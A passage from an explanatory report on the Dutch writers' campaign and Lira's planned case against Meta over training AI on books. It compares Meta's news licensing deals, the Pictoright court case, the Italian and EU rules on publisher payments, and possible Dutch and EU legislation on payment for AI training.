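A Meta employee gave a more tactical reason in an internal message from Kadrey's case, warning that if the company licensed even one book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". A company that pays some authors for training will find it harder to tell a judge that it owes the others nothing. Judge Chhabria has since rejected lost licence fees as a form of harm, so a licence would now do Meta less damage in his court. But an appeals court may disagree with him, and hundreds of other American authors are suing. A deal with Lira would give their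 lawyers a price to cite, so Meta has a good reason to postpone any agreement until the American cases are over.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason on the technology podcast *Decoder* in 2024. *Stop AI Theft*, an open letter from Australia's union for media and arts workers, the MEAA, quotes him as saying that creative workers "overestimate the value" of their work for training AI. He also said in the interview that if creators demanded it, Meta would not use their content, and that this would make little difference to the outcome. Excluding any one novelist's work would probably make little difference, but excluding the work of Dutch writers as a group would probably make more.

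### The deals Meta has made

Meta does pay for news. In October 2024 it agreed with Reuters to use the agency's reporting in its chatbot's answers. In December 2025 it announced deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today, People Inc. and Le Monde. Meta said these deals would give people more timely answers, with links to the publishers' sites. In March 2026 it also made a deal with News Corp, reportedly worth up to $50 million a year.

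That purpose explains why Meta pays for this material while it fights novelists in court. Meta needs a continuing supply of news for its chatbot, and a publisher can stop supplying it. A novelist whose book Meta copied in 2023 has nothing comparable to withhold. Meta has not announced a similar agreement with a book publisher.

Of the publishers Meta named in December 2025, only Le Monde is from outside the United States, and none publishes in Dutch. If Meta wanted Dutch news, it would probably go to DPG Media or Mediahuis first. The Dutch news publishers' association has said that it prefers deals to lawsuits. Such a deal could weaken the writers' campaign, because Meta could then say that it pays for Dutch texts.

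Freelancers might not get any of the money. The contracts are confidential, and the writers' share depends on the publisher. Le Monde has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI companies, and Dutch freelancers who kept their copyright could ask for a similar arrangement.

### What the protests in London and Australia achieved

The London protest closely resembled the one in Amsterdam. On 3 April 2025 around 100 authors marched to Meta's British headquarters, chanting "Meta, Meta, book thieves". Pheby (2025) reports in *Authors hold protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI* that the novelist AJ West brought a letter signed by Richard Osman, Kate Mosse and other well-known writers, but found the doors locked. West called it telling that a company which had taken billions of words was "now afraid of 500 words on one sheet of paper".

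Meta told the Guardian that it respects intellectual property rights and considers its use of information for training "consistent with existing law". It offered no talks. The Society of Authors wanted payment and more transparency, and encouraged writers to contact their members of parliament. West wanted the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to intervene.

British policy changed after the march, but a hundred people outside an office probably had little to do with it. At the time, the government was considering an exception that would let AI companies train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Abie Longstaff of the Society of Authors compared this to having to put a note on your wallet asking people not to steal it. In March 2026 the government said that it no longer preferred that option. By then it had come under greater pressure from a public consultation, in which only about 3%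 of more than 11,000 responses supported its plan, and from the House of Lords, which had spent months trying to add a transparency duty to a data bill. The change only preserved the existing law, and Meta still has not paid the authors who marched.

The Australian campaign has been longer and better organised. In July 2024 the MEAA asked a Senate committee for a right to opt out of training, compulsory payment for work already used, and a duty on companies to disclose what they trained on. It later started the "Stop AI Theft" campaign, with an open letter to the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. Global Voices (2026) reports that the campaign held talks with technology companies in August 2025 about transparency and payment. Two months later the Australian government ruled out a text and data mining exception, and repeated this in its National AI Plan in December.

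The campaign counts that as a success, with some justification. The government had been considering such an exception, and creative workers and media companies both opposed it. It is impossible to say how much the union contributed, because news publishers with far better access to ministers wanted the same thing. The MEAA did not get what it asked the Senate for. The decision stops Australian law from becoming more favourable to AI companies, but it does not oblige anyone to pay. It also hardly affects a company that trains its models in the United States.

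The union seems to have drawn the same conclusion. On its campaign page, *Stop AI Theft*, MEAA concedes that legislation alone will not be enough and that Meta "must be dragged to the negotiating table". Like the Dutch organisations, it is starting with Zuckerberg and Meta. There is no sign that Meta has met the union to discuss a payment.

Protests may still be useful in other ways, since they attract press coverage and show politicians that people care about an obscure part of copyright law. The Amsterdam protest, unlike the London one, can also attract people to sign the statements of support that Lira wants to show a judge.

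### Pictoright v Meta

Pictoright, another Dutch collective management organisation, began negotiating with Meta about a collective licence in 2021. It represents visual artists, photographers and architects, whose pictures people often post on Facebook and Instagram. The talks failed, and on 30 October 2023 Pictoright sued Meta Platforms Ireland in Amsterdam.

Meta and Pictoright mainly disagreed about how to calculate the fee. Meta wanted to estimate the value of Pictoright's repertoire with a "data discovery" tool, which identifies protected works on its platforms. Pictoright could not see how the tool worked, and its manual checks gave different results. It refused to continue on that basis and instead proposed a fee calculated from the number of users or as a percentage of Meta's revenue. According to CMS's *Amsterdam Court*, a law firm's summary of the case, Meta called that method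 unfounded and blamed Pictoright for the lack of an agreement.

On 20 November 2024 the Amsterdam District Court largely sided with Pictoright in an interim judgment. It held that Facebook and Instagram are online content-sharing services under Article 29c of the Dutch copyright act, so Meta needs permission for protected images on those platforms and must make its best efforts to obtain it. According to Ribbert and van Wengen (2025) in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, the judges also found Meta's method of setting a licence fee insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and thought it understandable that Pictoright had stopped negotiating. The fee should reflect the economic value of the rights, and both parties should be able to check how Meta arrived at it.

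The court had not awarded Pictoright any money. Headlines such as *Meta must obtain license for copyrighted works, Dutch court says* (Preiss, 2024) are accurate about Meta's duty but may give the impression that it had. The court asked Meta to explain its valuation method and planned to consult experts, after which the parties could negotiate again. It had not decided whether Meta had made its best efforts, and therefore whether Meta was liable for damages. In the latest reported step, the court appointed three experts to advise on how best to calculate the fee, according to Law360's *Dutch Court Asks Experts To Weigh Meta Copyright Licensing*.

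The case has little direct value as a precedent for AI training, although the title of the CMS summary refers to "AI-organised" content. Article 29c implements a European rule for platforms on which users share other people's work. Under that rule, the platform itself makes the pictures available to the public and has to approach the rightholders. Training involves copying, which a different exception may permit unless the rightholder objects. Meta also had no territorial defence against Pictoright, because it was showing the pictures to people in the Netherlands.

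Pictoright's experience of negotiating with Meta is still relevant to Lira. Even with a statute that required Meta to seek a licence, Pictoright had no agreement after more than three years of talks and a year in court. Lira has no such statute, and its dispute over numbers would be worse because it cannot look inside a training dataset, whereas Pictoright could at least look on Instagram for its members' pictures. But a Dutch court has now said that a rightholder may reject a calculation it cannot check. Lira could cite that in negotiations over a list of titles, even though the judges were applying another rule.

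The French case shows that Meta is willing to sign a collective licence under the platform rule, but that a licence may not settle the matter for long. In October 2024 Meta agreed to pay ADAGP, the French counterpart of Pictoright, for works shared on its platforms. That agreement expired, and the parties did not agree on terms for a new one. On 3 June 2026 ADAGP (2026) announced that it had no choice but to go to court, and said that the lapse affected the income of tens of thousands of artists. Meta's account may differ, but a licence from Lira should probably include a rule for what happens when it expires, for instance that Meta keeps paying the old fee until the parties or a court set a new one.

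Meta responds to lawsuits faster when a judge attaches a penalty. In the case over Facebook and Instagram feeds, the Amsterdam court threatened a fine for every day of delay, and on 11 March 2026 the Court of Appeal also ruled for Bits of Freedom, as EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports. Dutch users therefore keep their choice of feed. But changing a menu costs Meta very little, so the case is better evidence of how Dutch courts act than of whether Meta would pay for books.

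The lawsuit against Anthropic is a better example of one that produced money. In July 2025 Judge Alsup allowed three authors to represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of pirated books, with a trial set for December. Facing potentially ruinous damages, Anthropic agreed to settle within six weeks. Lira's planned case does not ask for damages, so it poses no such threat to Meta. Comparable pressure will have to come from the American suits or from a second Dutch claim.

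### What Italy did, and what the Netherlands could copy

A legislature could force Meta to negotiate. Italy has done this for news, and Meta went to court to stop it. Italian law gives press publishers a right to fair payment when online services use their articles. The services may not make a publisher's articles less visible during negotiations, and they must hand over the data needed to calculate the payment. If the parties fail to agree, the communications regulator AGCOM can set the amount, and it can fine a company that withholds data.

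Meta argued that these rules conflicted with EU copyright law and with its freedom to conduct a business. On 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled mostly against it. The judges accepted that the rules restrict Meta's freedom but found the restriction justified, subject to checks by the Italian court. According to the CJEU's press release, *De lidstaten mogen bepalen dat persuitgevers recht hebben op een billijke vergoeding* (2026), they reasoned that publishers start from a weak position because only the platforms know what revenue the articles generate.

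Under the Court's conditions, the payment must be the price of permission to use the articles, so publishers must remain free to refuse permission or to grant it for free. A company that does not use the articles owes nothing. The European Federation of Journalists wrote in *EU Court of Justice ruling confirms platforms must pay* that the Court had ordered Meta to compensate Italian publishers. That overstates the ruling, because the Court answered an Italian court's questions about EU law and left that court to decide the dispute.

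*Meta ruling gives EU nations roadmap to tougher rules on payments* (Preiss, 2026) describes the judgment as a guide for other member states, and the Netherlands could follow it. An Italian-style law would address two of the Dutch organisers' main complaints, Meta's unwillingness to negotiate and its secrecy about data. But the Italian law rests on the press publishers' right, which does not cover novels or, if Advocate General Szpunar is correct, training. The Dutch parliament would have to create new rules for books, and Meta would very probably challenge them.

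Meta could also stop using the material instead of paying for it. When Canada passed a law in 2023 that would have made platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta would still have this option in Europe once talks are over, because the CJEU requires that a company owe nothing if it doesn't use the material. Meta can easily omit Dutch books when training future models, but it is much harder to stop using them in models it has already trained, so a duty to negotiate would help most with payment for past use.

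Money for publishers does not automatically reach writers either. Wolters Kluwer's *The meek shall inherit the earth*, a commentary on the Meta judgment, argues for a residual remuneration right, a claim to payment that authors keep after transferring their copyright and cannot sign away. Such a right might help freelancers with unfavourable contracts more than a better deal between Meta and their publishers would, provided somebody collects the money for them.

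### Brussels and The Hague

The European Parliament has taken the writers' side on most points. In a resolution adopted by a large majority in March 2026, it called for fair payment, including for past use, and for detailed disclosure of the protected works in training data. It also wants a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer had not met its transparency duties, a court would assume it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. That would remove the main problem of evidence for a novelist who finds her book in LibGen but cannot see Meta's dataset.

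The resolution is not binding, and only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The 2019 copyright directive requires the Commission to review it, but no earlier than June 2026. Until then, the Commission's work on AI and copyright had focused on making the existing rules work, for example by consulting on which opt-out signals developers should recognise. Even if the review leads to a proposal for compulsory payment, writers would have to wait. The current directive took nearly five years from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 until the Netherlands put it into effect in June 2021.

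The AI Act could put pressure on Meta sooner. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to exclude known piracy sites when they crawl the web. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

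Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the maximum would be roughly $6 billion, more than a thousand times the €5 million fee in the earlier example. A fine near that size is unlikely, particularly while Meta's older models have until August 2027 to comply, and writers would not receive the money. Still, a formal investigation into its copyright policy would probably worry Meta more than anything Lira can do alone.

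Dutch rightholders have asked for more than ministers have proposed. Media companies wrote to the government asking for strict national legislation against "illegal scraping", and complained that some AI companies take articles from behind paywalls, according to Ad Valvas. Federatie Auteursrechtbelangen, a copyright federation of organisations of creators, publishers and collecting societies, wants AI companies to obtain informed consent before training and to pay fairly for it. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* covers Dutch plans for laws on deepfakes, web archiving and the supervision of collecting societies, but mentions no government bill on payment for AI training.

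The Dutch parliament cannot abolish the text and data mining exception on its own, because EU law requires every member state to offer it. But rules of evidence are largely national, so parliament could probably introduce a presumption of use, as French senators proposed for France in December 2025. This modest legal change would matter a great deal to anyone who later sued Meta for damages.

It would also take time. The Dutch culture minister hopes to finish a far less controversial law, which would let heritage institutions archive websites, by the end of 2029. A planned law on collective management is further along, since the government opened a public consultation on it in 2026. The federation says that under this law the supervisor would no longer have to approve certain decisions in advance. That could let Lira more quickly adopt rules for distributing AI money, but it would not require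 Meta to pay any.

Without waiting for Meta or the government, Dutch authors and book publishers can settle who may license a novel for AI training and how they will split the fee. In 2025 the federation started negotiations between creators and four groups of companies, including publishers of general books, and the agenda includes possible collective agreements about AI. If authors and publishers agree on these points there, Meta can no longer argue, as it did in California, that confusion over the rights is a reason not to buy a licence.
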